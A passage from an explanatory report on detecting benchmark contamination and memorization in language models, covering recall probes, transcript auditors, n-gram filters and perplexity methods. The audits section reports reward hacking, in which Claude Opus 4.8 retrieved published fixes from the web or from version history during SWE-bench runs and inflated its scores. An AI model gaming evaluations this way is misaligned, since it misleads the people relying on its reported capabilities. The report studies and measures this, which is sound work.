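In their earlier test, where models had to rewrite functions removed from the code, the researchers also checked whether each model's version was closer to the buggy code or the repaired code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the repaired code was 6.2 points higher than its overlap with the buggy code. On newer issues, six of the eight models wrote functions closer to the buggy code, as one would expect if they had seen the old function in training but not its repair. Comparing the two overlaps gives better evidence than measuring overlap with the repaired function alone, because general familiarity with a project should make a model's code resemble both versions.

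In a real SWE-bench run, remembering the file path may save the model only a little searching. Liang and colleagues don't report whether models pass more often on the tasks where they could name the file.

### Claude with only a bug report or a list of files

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They let the models name several files, and in one version of the test they also supplied the paths of all the files in the repository. For comparison they used BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports from which they took five popular Python projects, and SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new issues. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

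| Source of the bug reports | Report only: all files found | Report only: at least one found | With file list: all files found | With file list: at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

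The researchers stress the first column, where Claude did about five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. That comparison is probably unfair. When Claude found at least one correct file, it found all of them 89% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 28% of the time on BeetleBox. This is probably because a SWE-bench repair usually changes a single file, while repairs in the other collections more often change several. The paper doesn't give the number of files per repair, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

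Finding at least one file is a fairer measure, though it favours repairs that change many files. When Claude had only the report, it still did far better by this measure on SWE-bench Verified than on the January 2025 issues (72.8% against 34.9%). When it also had the file list, it did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified (83.6% against 87.2%). Claude could therefore match new bug reports to files about as well as old ones when it had the file names. Its advantage on SWE-bench Verified came from already knowing those names, which it could have learned from the public code of Django and the other projects.

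Claude scored 87.2% on issues too new for its training data, which shows that file names and a bug report are often enough to solve the task. This counts against Prathifkumar and colleagues' view that the task is "logically impossible to solve" and that success is a sign that the benchmark itself leaked. Their study adds some support to Liang and colleagues' findings, but it has no newer issues drawn specifically from the SWE-bench repositories, so it is worse at separating memory of the benchmark from knowledge of well-known projects.

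### Keywords in place of a question

A correct answer to a partial question shows memorization only if the missing part is needed to work out the answer. *LogitTrace* shortens a problem that asks for the smallest rotation, in degrees, that makes a regular pentagon coincide with its original position. The shortened prompt, "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", still contains enough information to work out the answer. The model answered 72 and gave a full explanation, which *LogitTrace* considers unlikely to come from genuine reasoning.

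The keywords still contain the whole problem, though. A pentagon has five sides, and 360 / 5 = 72. When the researchers changed the pentagon to a hexagon, the same model correctly answered 60, so it could do the calculation. When they asked about a polygon with 4.5 sides, the model noted that this was impossible, but applied the formula anyway and answered 80. That was a poor way to handle a meaningless question, but the model calculated the 80 rather than recalling it.

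A keyword test would give much stronger evidence of contamination if it left out a number that the answer depended on. The test that gave Qwen2.5-7B an unfinished MATH-500 question did this, and the model supplied the missing 2²⁴.

### Image questions without the image

Models can often answer questions from visual benchmarks without seeing the images, even though the questions are meant to require them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six such benchmarks without the images or videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. The models often described the missing image in detail, as though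 they had seen it.

Some researchers use this kind of success to test for contamination. *PISA-Bench* (2025), which uses questions from the international school tests, hypothesizes that a model that answers correctly without the picture has seen the same or similar questions before. The models it tested did much worse without pictures, which it took as confirmation that they had not trained on the benchmark. Both inferences are unsafe, because a model can answer an unseen question correctly by guessing, and a large average drop can hide a few questions that it remembers.

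Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can do well on questions about chest X-rays by guessing from the text alone. They took a small text-only version of Qwen2.5, released about nine months before the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On test questions that had never been public, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, since it could not have memorized the test questions. This is an extreme case of the benefit that Spiesberger and colleagues found from training on half of a benchmark.

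Even without such training, many questions are easy to guess. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a set of university-level questions. The paper attributes this to wording that leaves only one plausible option or to questions that general knowledge is enough to answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on the video benchmark MMVU without the videos. Language models that had never trained on images did at least as well as models that had. This suggests that guessing is the main cause, although the researchers think contamination may contribute. Questions can be made harder to guess. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a new benchmark based on recordings from a person's point of view, a text-only model scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected by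 chance.

Prompt wording also changes the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They suspect that without this warning, the model uses hidden patterns in the questions, but the warning may instead make it more cautious. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named them. Leaked test questions may explain this, as the researchers suggest, but a name such as MicroVQA might also cue the model to the benchmark's usual style or its subject, microscopy. A fair comparison between old and new questions therefore has to use the same prompt for both.

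### Separating guesses from memories

One way to deal with guessable questions is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA. But the benchmark's questions have five options, so three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49% of them. The filter removes questions answered by inference or a lucky guess along with those answered from memory. It also distorts the remaining scores. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. The filter had kept only questions that the model got wrong without the image, and a model that repeats its earlier answer to such a question will be wrong again. The researchers rightly advise using these scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

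*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with diagrams, maps or other visual material. Without this material, five commercial models averaged 51.5%, about twice the 25.9% expected by chance. To examine why models succeed, the researchers sorted the responses of two of them by the method the model appeared to use.

Claude Sonnet 4 never claimed to remember a question. Gemini 3 Pro did so 253 times, in about a tenth of its responses. It seems to have been right about the source in only 56 of those cases, where the researchers could match the claim exactly to the original exam. Its answers were correct 54% of the time when it claimed to remember the question, compared with 68% when it used subject knowledge or eliminated implausible options. This supports the earlier point that a statement such as "I recall this problem" is weak evidence until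 someone checks it.

Dang and colleagues conclude that image-free success on their benchmark comes from ordinary exam technique rather than contamination. That is probably right for most of the questions, but their method detects memorization only when a model's output mentions it. A model that recalls an answer and then writes a plausible argument for it would count as using subject knowledge. Removing the 56 confirmed questions barely changed the models' average score with images, but those questions make up only 2% of the benchmark, so they could not have changed the average much. Gemini's own score is more informative. It rose slightly, from 86.33% to 86.43%, which suggests that these questions had not been inflating it.

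A better design would combine the approaches. A text-only model older than the benchmark could show which questions are guessable, and new questions from the same exam series could show how well the tested model guesses answers it can't have memorized. If the tested model outperformed the older one only on questions that were already public, memorization would be a good explanation. The benefit of an image varies too much for a single threshold to work everywhere. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas.

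### The old answer to a changed question

A tester can also change a question so that its correct answer changes. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) does this with pictures. In one example, the researchers used an image generator to replace a speed limit sign in a street scene while keeping the rest of the composition. The question and its options stayed the same, but the correct option changed from B to C. A model that reads the sign should now answer C, but one that has memorized the question may still answer B.

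A fall in accuracy after such a change is ambiguous, because the new sign might be harder to read, the new numbers in a mathematics problem might be less convenient, or the new answer key might contain a mistake. But these problems would rarely lead a model to give the old answer. In the rewritten GSM8K question, Emily's notebooks have 15 × 90 / 5 = 270 pages each. A model might skip the division and answer 1,350, or divide by the wrong number. It is hard to see how it would reach 160, the answer to the question about Jack's books, unless it had been exposed to that question. An answer of 160 therefore has a high likelihood ratio for exposure, even if exposed models give it only occasionally.

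Unlike recitation, the old answer also shows that memory determined what the model answered. On the original question, answering from memory would have been marked correct, but it would have raised the score only if the model could not have solved the question anyway.

The error is weaker evidence of contamination in a multiple-choice test, because a model that picks at random among the three wrong options of four will choose the old answer in a third of its mistakes. General expectations can also produce the old answer. Dang and colleagues warn that when an image contradicts what a model expects, the model may follow its expectation and ignore the image. If most roads of a certain kind have the speed limit on the original sign, a model that has never seen the question might still choose B. Testers should therefore count how often models that predate the benchmark give the old answer, and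 prefer changes that make it a mistake that a model is unlikely to make without having seen the question.

The Zero-CoT Probe already produces the data for such a count. The reported measure is how often models answer the renumbered questions correctly, but the wrong answers could be more informative. If many of a model's mistakes were old answers, they would show which questions it had probably memorized, while the gap in accuracy can only show that it had memorized some. Finding few old answers would be much weaker evidence that a model is clean, because new numbers may prompt it to calculate even when it remembers the original.

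## Audits of whole sets of transcripts

If a model gives the old answer to a changed question, that can show it relied on memory for that item. A benchmark score combines hundreds of items, so to find out how far memory inflated the score, evaluators have to check every run by the same rule and then recalculate it. Because a single run can fill hundreds of pages, they give much of the reading to an auditor model, a language model that examines and rates each run or answer.

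### Anthropic's patch auditor

Anthropic did this kind of audit for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos Preview had scored far higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in nine programming languages. Anthropic had tried to filter the benchmarks out of its training data but still saw some signs of memorization on all three. It used the audit to check whether memorization explained the improvement.

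The auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the audited model had memorized the solution. Code identical to the gold patch raises the estimate if other code would have worked as well, and so do comments with the same distinctive wording. The auditor is instructed to discount overlap that a competent programmer would have produced anyway. A separate rule flags patches that repeat a substantial part of the gold patch's comments word for word. Comments are useful evidence because they don't affect how the code runs, so the task rarely requires a particular wording.

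The gold patch for django-11099, for example, is so simple that many correct repairs would look the same. The auditor should give a matching patch a low score even if the model had memorized it. Missing that memorization would do little harm because the model probably didn't need it to solve the task. A patch that reproduced the exact warning message required by one of the original SWE-bench tasks should get a high score.

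The method relies on the finished patches, which can hide how the model arrived at them. In one case that Anthropic describes, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and only then seemed to recall the original. Its final patch contained the gold patch's exact helper functions, so a reader who saw only the patch would probably conclude that the model had relied entirely on memory. The transcript suggests that it might have passed without recalling the original, but can't confirm this, because the model ran its own tests and not the hidden ones. If the hidden tests called one of those helper functions by name, the model's first solution could have failed where its final patch passed.

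### Recalculating the scores at every threshold

To remove suspicious tasks, an evaluator has to choose a threshold above which a number is too high. Anthropic recalculated the benchmark scores at thresholds across the whole range rather than commit to one. At a threshold of 1, every task stays in and the scores are the official ones. At 0.7, a task stays only if no patch for it received a number above 0.7. The audit covered every attempt by Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One patch above the threshold from any of them removed the task for all three, so the models were always scored on the same tasks.

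Anthropic uses 0.7 as its reference point and describes it as a deliberately broad filter. The filter removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduces Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table shows each lead minus those 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Lead at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
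| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | at least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | at least 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | at least 6.0 |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks remained. It also improved on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which do not appear in any training data. Anthropic concludes in one place that memorization does not explain the gains and in another that it is not a primary explanation. The second conclusion fits the figures better, since a loss of 3.5 points would be more than a third of the lead on SWE-bench Multilingual.

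The sweep measures Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 but is much weaker evidence about the scores themselves. If both models remember the same repairs, both scores are too high and the gap between them barely changes. There is some reason to suspect this on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in 82 of its 500 tasks, which leaves 418. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones in an average run. A strong model can work around some of the faults, but 51 is a lot of tasks to pass that way. Anthropic doesn't list the tasks its auditor flagged, so outsiders can't check how many of these passes were among them.

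A lower threshold also doesn't catch memories that don't show in the patch. A model might remember which file the developers changed, or that the repair needs a parameter called `edit_only`, and write everything else in its own way. The patch would look quite unlike the original, and the auditor might rate it close to 0. The task would then stay in the set until the threshold was low enough to remove almost all the others.

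### Whether the filter removes easy tasks

Two patches can match because the task has only one natural solution. The filter may well remove some simple tasks of this kind, but they can't make up most of what it removes. If they did, the remaining tasks would be harder and every model's score would fall. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 instead score higher on the remaining tasks, so the removed tasks were harder than average for them. Mythos Preview's score stays roughly the same.

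Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that the other models could not solve. The published figures give an idea of how large the effect could be. If M is the lead on the whole benchmark, f is the share of tasks removed and d is the fall in the lead, then

lead on the removed tasks = M + d × (1 − f) / f

With d at 3.5 points, the added term is about 20 points if the filter removed 15% of the tasks and about 40 if it removed 8%. So on the benchmark where Mythos Preview's lead fell most, its lead was about 20 to 40 points larger on the suspicious tasks than on the benchmark as a whole.

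Memory could produce a gap of that size, but so could how the filter selects tasks. A patch that closely resembles the gold patch nearly always passes the tests. If most of the flagged patches came from Mythos Preview, the removed tasks would include unusually many of its successes, whether or not it remembered anything. Anthropic doesn't break the flags down by model.

False alarms can also accumulate across attempts. Suppose that each of the three models made five attempts at every task and that the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of patches. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, which is nearly enough to account for everything the filter removed at 0.7. In practice the auditor would tend to make the same mistake on several patches for the same task, so fewer tasks would be wrongly flagged. Running the auditor on tasks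 too recent for any of the models to have seen would show the real false-alarm rate, but Anthropic reports no such check.

The choice of auditor may matter too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes a different part of Anthropic's testing, the alignment assessment, for relying mostly on evaluators from the same model family, which may agree because they share assumptions. A Claude auditor might likewise see the code that Claude models tend to write as the natural solution and discount overlap that a programmer would find odd. Adding a second auditor from another developer would be an easy safeguard.

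### Later models

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) give new scores on all three benchmarks and refer readers to the Mythos Preview audit for their memorization screening. Neither card reports how many of the new model's patches the auditor flagged or what the model scores without the flagged tasks. The earlier results can't substitute for these figures, because the newer models were trained on different data and may have memorized different tasks.

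The description of SWE-bench Pro did change. The cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 describe the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage", although the Mythos Preview card also reports signs of memorization on it. The Sonnet 5 card uses "reduced" instead of "no", which is more accurate.

Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its results by the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It still reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 89.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, without mentioning any screening alongside the scores. It also reported 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. New tasks avoid the problem at first, but they can leak later. Anthropic also found that DeepSWE's hidden tests often reject valid solutions, a fault it shares with SWE-bench.

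### Telling recall from lookup

A patch copied from a web page looks the same as one recalled from training, but an auditor can often tell them apart by checking the tool calls. A reviewer finds where each distinctive detail in the answer first appears in the transcript. If it first appears in a web page or another tool result, the model found it during the run. If it first appears in the model's own reasoning or code, the model recalled, inferred or guessed it.

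Telling whether a model remembered a detail or looked it up requires the complete tool results. If a log records only the commands, or truncates long results, a detail the model looked up can appear to have no source. A model can also do both, by remembering where a fix is and then fetching it.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, alongside its editor. ("Reward hacking" means earning a score in a way the test's designers did not intend.) The audit covered 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. For each run, the auditor saw the task and the full transcript but not the result, and decided whether the model had retrieved the known fix.

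Besides the 57% of runs in which Opus 4.8 found the published fix online, the auditor identified 9% in which the model took it from the project's version history. The packaged copies of the code included changes made after the bug was fixed, so the model could search for the commit that repaired it. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, but Cursor was using older copies. In all, the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs.

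One of the commands that Jain prints queries GitHub for the files changed in pull request 14092 of Apache Druid, a database project. The command is clearly a lookup, but if neither the prompt nor an earlier search supplied the pull request number, it would also be evidence of recall, much like Gemini's ability to connect the number 11099 with the right Django bug.

Another transcript shows how a test environment can prompt a search. The task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The model tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the environment was built after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The model inferred that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix.

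### How much the lookups raised the scores

Cursor then repeated the tests under stricter conditions. It removed the version history until scoring and blocked internet access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. The table compares the models' scores at their highest tested effort settings (Composer 2.5 has only one setting).

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard | SWE-bench Multilingual, strict |
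|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | not given | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fell by under 1 point | | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 ranked last of these four models on SWE-bench Multilingual under the standard conditions but second under the strict ones. Run-time lookup can therefore change a ranking, whereas Anthropic's filter for memorized patches did not.

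However, most of the lookups seem not to have affected the result. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, and 63% of those passes, about 400, involved retrieving the fix. Under the strict conditions, its score was only 14.1 points lower, a difference of about 103 tasks. So the model could have passed without the lookup in roughly three out of four cases. The number of passes that depended on a lookup may be even smaller, because blocking the internet also cuts off documentation that a programmer would legitimately use.

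The strict score isn't necessarily clean either. Some of the remaining passes may come from memory, because cutting off the web does not erase what a model learned in training. The package sites could also be a loophole, because unless the software pins the library's version, a model might download a newer, repaired one, as o3 did in CAISI's tests.

Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is 69.2%, much closer to Cursor's strict score than to its standard one. The two companies used different software to run the model, which can change a score by several points, but the comparison suggests that Cursor's original conditions contributed substantially to the 87.1% score. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that models tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to work without stopping.

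Cursor has an interest in the conclusion, since it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, partly because the tasks come from private code, and an audit that undermines public benchmarks helps that case. But the company also published an unflattering result for its own model, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison between standard and strict scores is easier to trust than the 63% figure because it doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement, and other evaluators could repeat it.

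### The BrowseComp audit

BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, measures how well a model searches, so evaluators can't prevent contamination by cutting off internet access. They have to keep the model away from pages that give away the benchmark's answers, then check the transcripts for any such pages it found anyway.

Anthropic first reported a score of 86.81% for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. One copy of the model divided up each question, and other copies did the searching. In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged 11 questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic added the leaked sources to its list of blocked sites and ran the 11 questions again. Eight of the new answers were still correct, and the score fell to 86.57%.

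The three lost answers may not all have depended on the leaks. A model's answers vary from run to run, and all 11 had been correct the first time, so rerunning them could only leave the score unchanged or lower it. If Opus 4.6 normally repeated about 87% of its correct answers, it would lose one or two out of 11 by chance. Rerunning some unflagged correct answers would have provided a comparison, but the correction is so small that this hardly matters.

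The same system found three more such answers in Opus 4.6's single-agent results. This time Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic rechecked only the highest-scoring single-agent configuration, so the others may still include such answers.

An audit of lookups doesn't measure how many answers the model already knew. To examine this for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked it the BrowseComp questions with no tools and no extended thinking, and it got 24.0% right. In some replies, which ran to more than 5,000 tokens, the model worked through the possibilities by deduction, so correct answers there may not have come from memory. When Anthropic counted only shorter replies, 15.1% of answers were correct, which it considers a better upper limit on memorization.

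Even that limit is rough, because a short correct reply may come from general knowledge and a longer one may come from memory. A model that fails to produce an answer unprompted might also still recognize it in search results. The lookup audit flagged only 11 questions, less than 1% of the benchmark, but memory could have supplied many more answers without a suspicious tool call. The figures come from different models, so they can't be added together or compared exactly.

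### Tools and human reviewers

Evaluators can use existing tools for these audits. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which reads logs from the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, both use language models to search collections of transcripts for a behaviour the user describes. For example, a user could ask for every run in which the model names a function before any tool result mentions it. The results depend on how well the user describes the behaviour, and agreement with human reviewers on one question is weak evidence of agreement on another. People therefore need to label a sample of transcripts for each new audit.

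Published audits give little information of this kind. Jain reports no comparison between Cursor's auditor and human reviewers, and Anthropic reports none for its patch auditor. Anthropic did use human reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. When Opus 4.6 took the test with web access, a Claude model read all the transcripts and flagged those in which Opus seemed to have found answers on pages about the exam. The reviewers read every flagged transcript, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic does not say how many flags the reviewers rejected.

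Checking the flagged transcripts catches false alarms but not misses. When Anthropic improved its software, it found three cases it had missed on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A more direct way to find misses is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor passed. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers found no lookups in 100 transcripts, the true share could still be as high as 3%. On BrowseComp, that would be about 38 questions, more than three times as many as the audit found.

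### What an audit costs

The cost of a full audit depends mostly on how much text the auditor has to read. Mythos Preview used an average of 226,000 tokens per question on BrowseComp, according to Anthropic, so one run of the benchmark produces about 286 million tokens. In June 2026, Anthropic's list prices per million input tokens were $3 for its Sonnet models and $5 for Opus 4.8. Reading every transcript once would cost about $860 with Sonnet or $1,430 with Opus 4.8. Writing a 1,000-token verdict on each transcript would add only $20 to $30.

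Longer transcripts cost proportionally more to audit. Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million tokens per question in its best single-agent run, which raises the estimate to about $4,200 with Sonnet and $7,000 with Opus 4.8. Many of those transcripts would exceed the million tokens these models can read at once, so the auditor would have to read them in parts and might miss a connection between a search and a much later answer.

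Auditing only the patches is far cheaper than auditing full transcripts. Three models with five attempts each at the 1,528 tasks in Anthropic's sweep would produce 22,920 patches. If each comparison took 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, which are guesses, the audit would cost roughly $520 with Sonnet. An evaluator could start with the patches and send only the suspicious runs to an auditor that reads the full transcript. This would save money but miss cases where the model looked up a solution and rewrote it in its own words.

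Human time is the scarcer resource. At 20 minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 400 hours to read every transcript from one run of BrowseComp, but less than four hours to check the 11 that Anthropic's system flagged.

### What to do with flagged runs

After an audit flags runs, the evaluator can mark the answers wrong, remove the items, or repeat the runs with the leaked source blocked. The next table shows each remedy applied to the BrowseComp team result and to Cursor's test of Opus 4.8. The scores for marking answers wrong and for removing items are calculated from the published figures.

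| Remedy | BrowseComp, 11 answers flagged | SWE-bench Pro, about 400 passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.81% | 87.1% |
| Mark the answers wrong | 85.94% | about 32% |
| Remove the items | 86.69% | about 75% to 95% |
| Repeat with the source blocked | 86.57% | 73.0% |

How flagged answers are scored changes the result by less than a point when there are only 11 flags, but in Cursor's test it affects the score more than anything else. Marking every looked-up answer wrong assumes that the model could not have solved the task itself, which the strict run shows is usually false. The resulting 32% is therefore far too low as a measure of coding skill. Marking these answers wrong may still be a reasonable penalty if the rules forbade lookups and the evaluator wants to discourage them.

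Removing the items leaves a different and smaller test. The range in the table is wide because an evaluator would also have to remove the failed runs that involved a lookup, and Cursor's figures don't show exactly how many there were. The tasks where a model chose not to search may also be the ones it found easy. When several models are compared, the set of removed tasks depends on which models took part, so adding a model can change the scores of all the others.

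Repeating the runs gives the closest estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak. It takes few resources when only a few items need it. If a large share of runs is affected, the evaluator should repeat the whole benchmark, as Cursor did, so that every task has the same conditions. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. According to Opus 4.8's card, Anthropic reran older models on BrowseComp with a better list of blocked sites but also changed two other settings, so the new scores don't show how much the blocking mattered.

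This remedy is unavailable for recall, because an evaluator can't block a model's memory. The remaining options are to remove the suspicious items, to omit the benchmark, as Anthropic did with MMMU-Pro for Mythos Preview, or to publish a range of scores. A range is most informative if it includes each model's score at several thresholds, the number of tasks left at each one, and a list of the flagged tasks. Anthropic's sweep charts the first two. With the list as well, outsiders could compare the flags with the tasks that OpenAI found faulty and judge which passes look like recall.

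## Comparison with n-gram overlap and perplexity

Transcript clues come from what a model writes, while two older methods use other evidence. An n-gram filter compares test items with the training data, so it can find a copy before the model trains on it. A perplexity test measures how well a trained model predicts an item's wording, and doesn't require the model to answer the question.

### How an n-gram filter works

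An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's filter for evaluations with long items split the training documents and the evaluations into 20-grams, then dropped every document that had more than a 40% overlap with any evaluation.

The card doesn't say what the 40% is a share of. If the test item is the denominator, the calculation is

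overlap = (20-grams of the item that also occur in the document) / (all 20-grams of the item)

A 60-token item has 41 overlapping 20-grams. If a web page copies the item but changes token 30, the 20 sequences that include that token no longer match. The other 21 still do, so the overlap is 51% and the filter drops the page. If the page changes tokens 20 and 40 instead, only the sequence from token 41 to token 60 still matches. The overlap falls to 2% and the filter keeps the page in the training data, even though 58 of the 60 tokens are identical.

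The table adds a few other edits and shows what would happen with sequences of eight tokens.

| Tokens changed | Matching 20-grams (of 41) | Matching 8-grams (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| 1 | 40 (98%) | 52 (98%) |
| 30 | 21 (51%) | 45 (85%) |
| 30 and 31 | 20 (49%) | 44 (83%) |
| 20 and 40 | 1 (2%) | 37 (70%) |

For n-gram overlap, the location of edits matters more than their number. Shorter n-grams survive scattered edits much better, but they also match stock phrases, such as "m and n are relatively prime positive integers", which appears in many AIME questions. Changing the length doesn't help with a translation, because it shares almost no n-grams with the original.

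The denominator matters as much as the threshold. A web page of 2,000 tokens has 1,981 20-grams. If the page quotes the 60-token item exactly, the 41 matches are 100% of the item's 20-grams but only 2% of the page's. A filter that divided by document length would therefore remove copies of a benchmark file but keep most blog posts that discuss a single question.

Anthropic had a separate rule for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA, which removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs. This rule also works best on copied files, since a page with four exact pairs would pass. A third filter removed documents with canary strings.

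N-gram filters also raise false alarms. Some reading tests take a passage from Wikipedia and add a question. An item with a 300-token passage and a 20-token question has 301 20-grams, and 281 of them appear in the Wikipedia article. The overlap is 93%, but the article contains neither the question nor the marked answer. A developer loses little by removing one such article from the training data, but an outsider would be seriously mistaken to treat the 93% as evidence of contamination.

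Only someone with the training data can run this test. For most commercial models, that means the developer.

### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how well these probabilities fit a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A text the model has memorized has a perplexity close to 1.

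Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of contamination, because some texts are easy to predict. A licence notice or a very standard question can have low perplexity in a model that has never seen it. Testers therefore try to correct for how predictable a text is, for example by comparing its perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, can shrink it.

Min-K% Prob, from 2023, was another early attempt. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20%. The idea is that a new text nearly always contains a few surprises, such as an unusual name or number, while a memorized text contains hardly any. Averaging over every token would hide these surprises among the many predictable words.

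All these methods need the model's probability for each token of a text the tester supplies, which usually limits outsiders to open models, as with watermark tests. When available, these probabilities can reveal more than the model's answers do, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math in the Zero-CoT Probe.

### Testing a whole benchmark with CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoDeC, a method that uses the same probabilities differently. It measures how an item's probability changes when another item from the same benchmark comes before it, rather than whether the probability is high. For a new benchmark, the extra item usually raises the probability because it shows the model the style and format. For a benchmark from the training data, the extra item adds little because the model has already learned these, and it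 may even lower the probability by disturbing the memorized sequence.

For each item x, the tester calculates the average log-probability of its tokens with and without the extra item:

Δ(x) = log-probability with context − log-probability without context

The score for a benchmark of N items is the share for which the context made the model less confident:

S = (1/N) × (number of items with Δ(x) < 0)

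If the extra item lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. An untrained model scores about 50% on any set of questions, because its confidence moves up or down at random, so a score of 85% does not mean that the model has seen 85% of the questions.

Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 open models with public training data. For each model, they collected datasets it had trained on and datasets published later. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where chance is 50%.

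| Method | AUC over all models |
|---|---|
| CoDeC | 99.9% |
| Adjustment for compressibility (zlib) | 89.6% |
| Min-K% Prob | 78.5% |
| Average log-probability | 75.7% |

The near-perfect figure probably overstates how well the method works. The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, such as books and scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites, so some of the difference in scores may come from the kind of text.

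A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same dataset before and after exposure. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the CoDeC score always rose above 90%. This is better evidence that the method responds to training, although fine-tuning on a single dataset gives a model far more exposure to it than seeing a benchmark once among trillions of other tokens.

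CoDeC cannot identify which items a model saw. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that had not been in its training data. A model trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions could likewise score high on the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues accept this, and say that a high score shows reliance on patterns specific to the dataset but does not prove that the dataset was in the training data. The score measures familiarity with a benchmark's format at least as much as memory of individual items.

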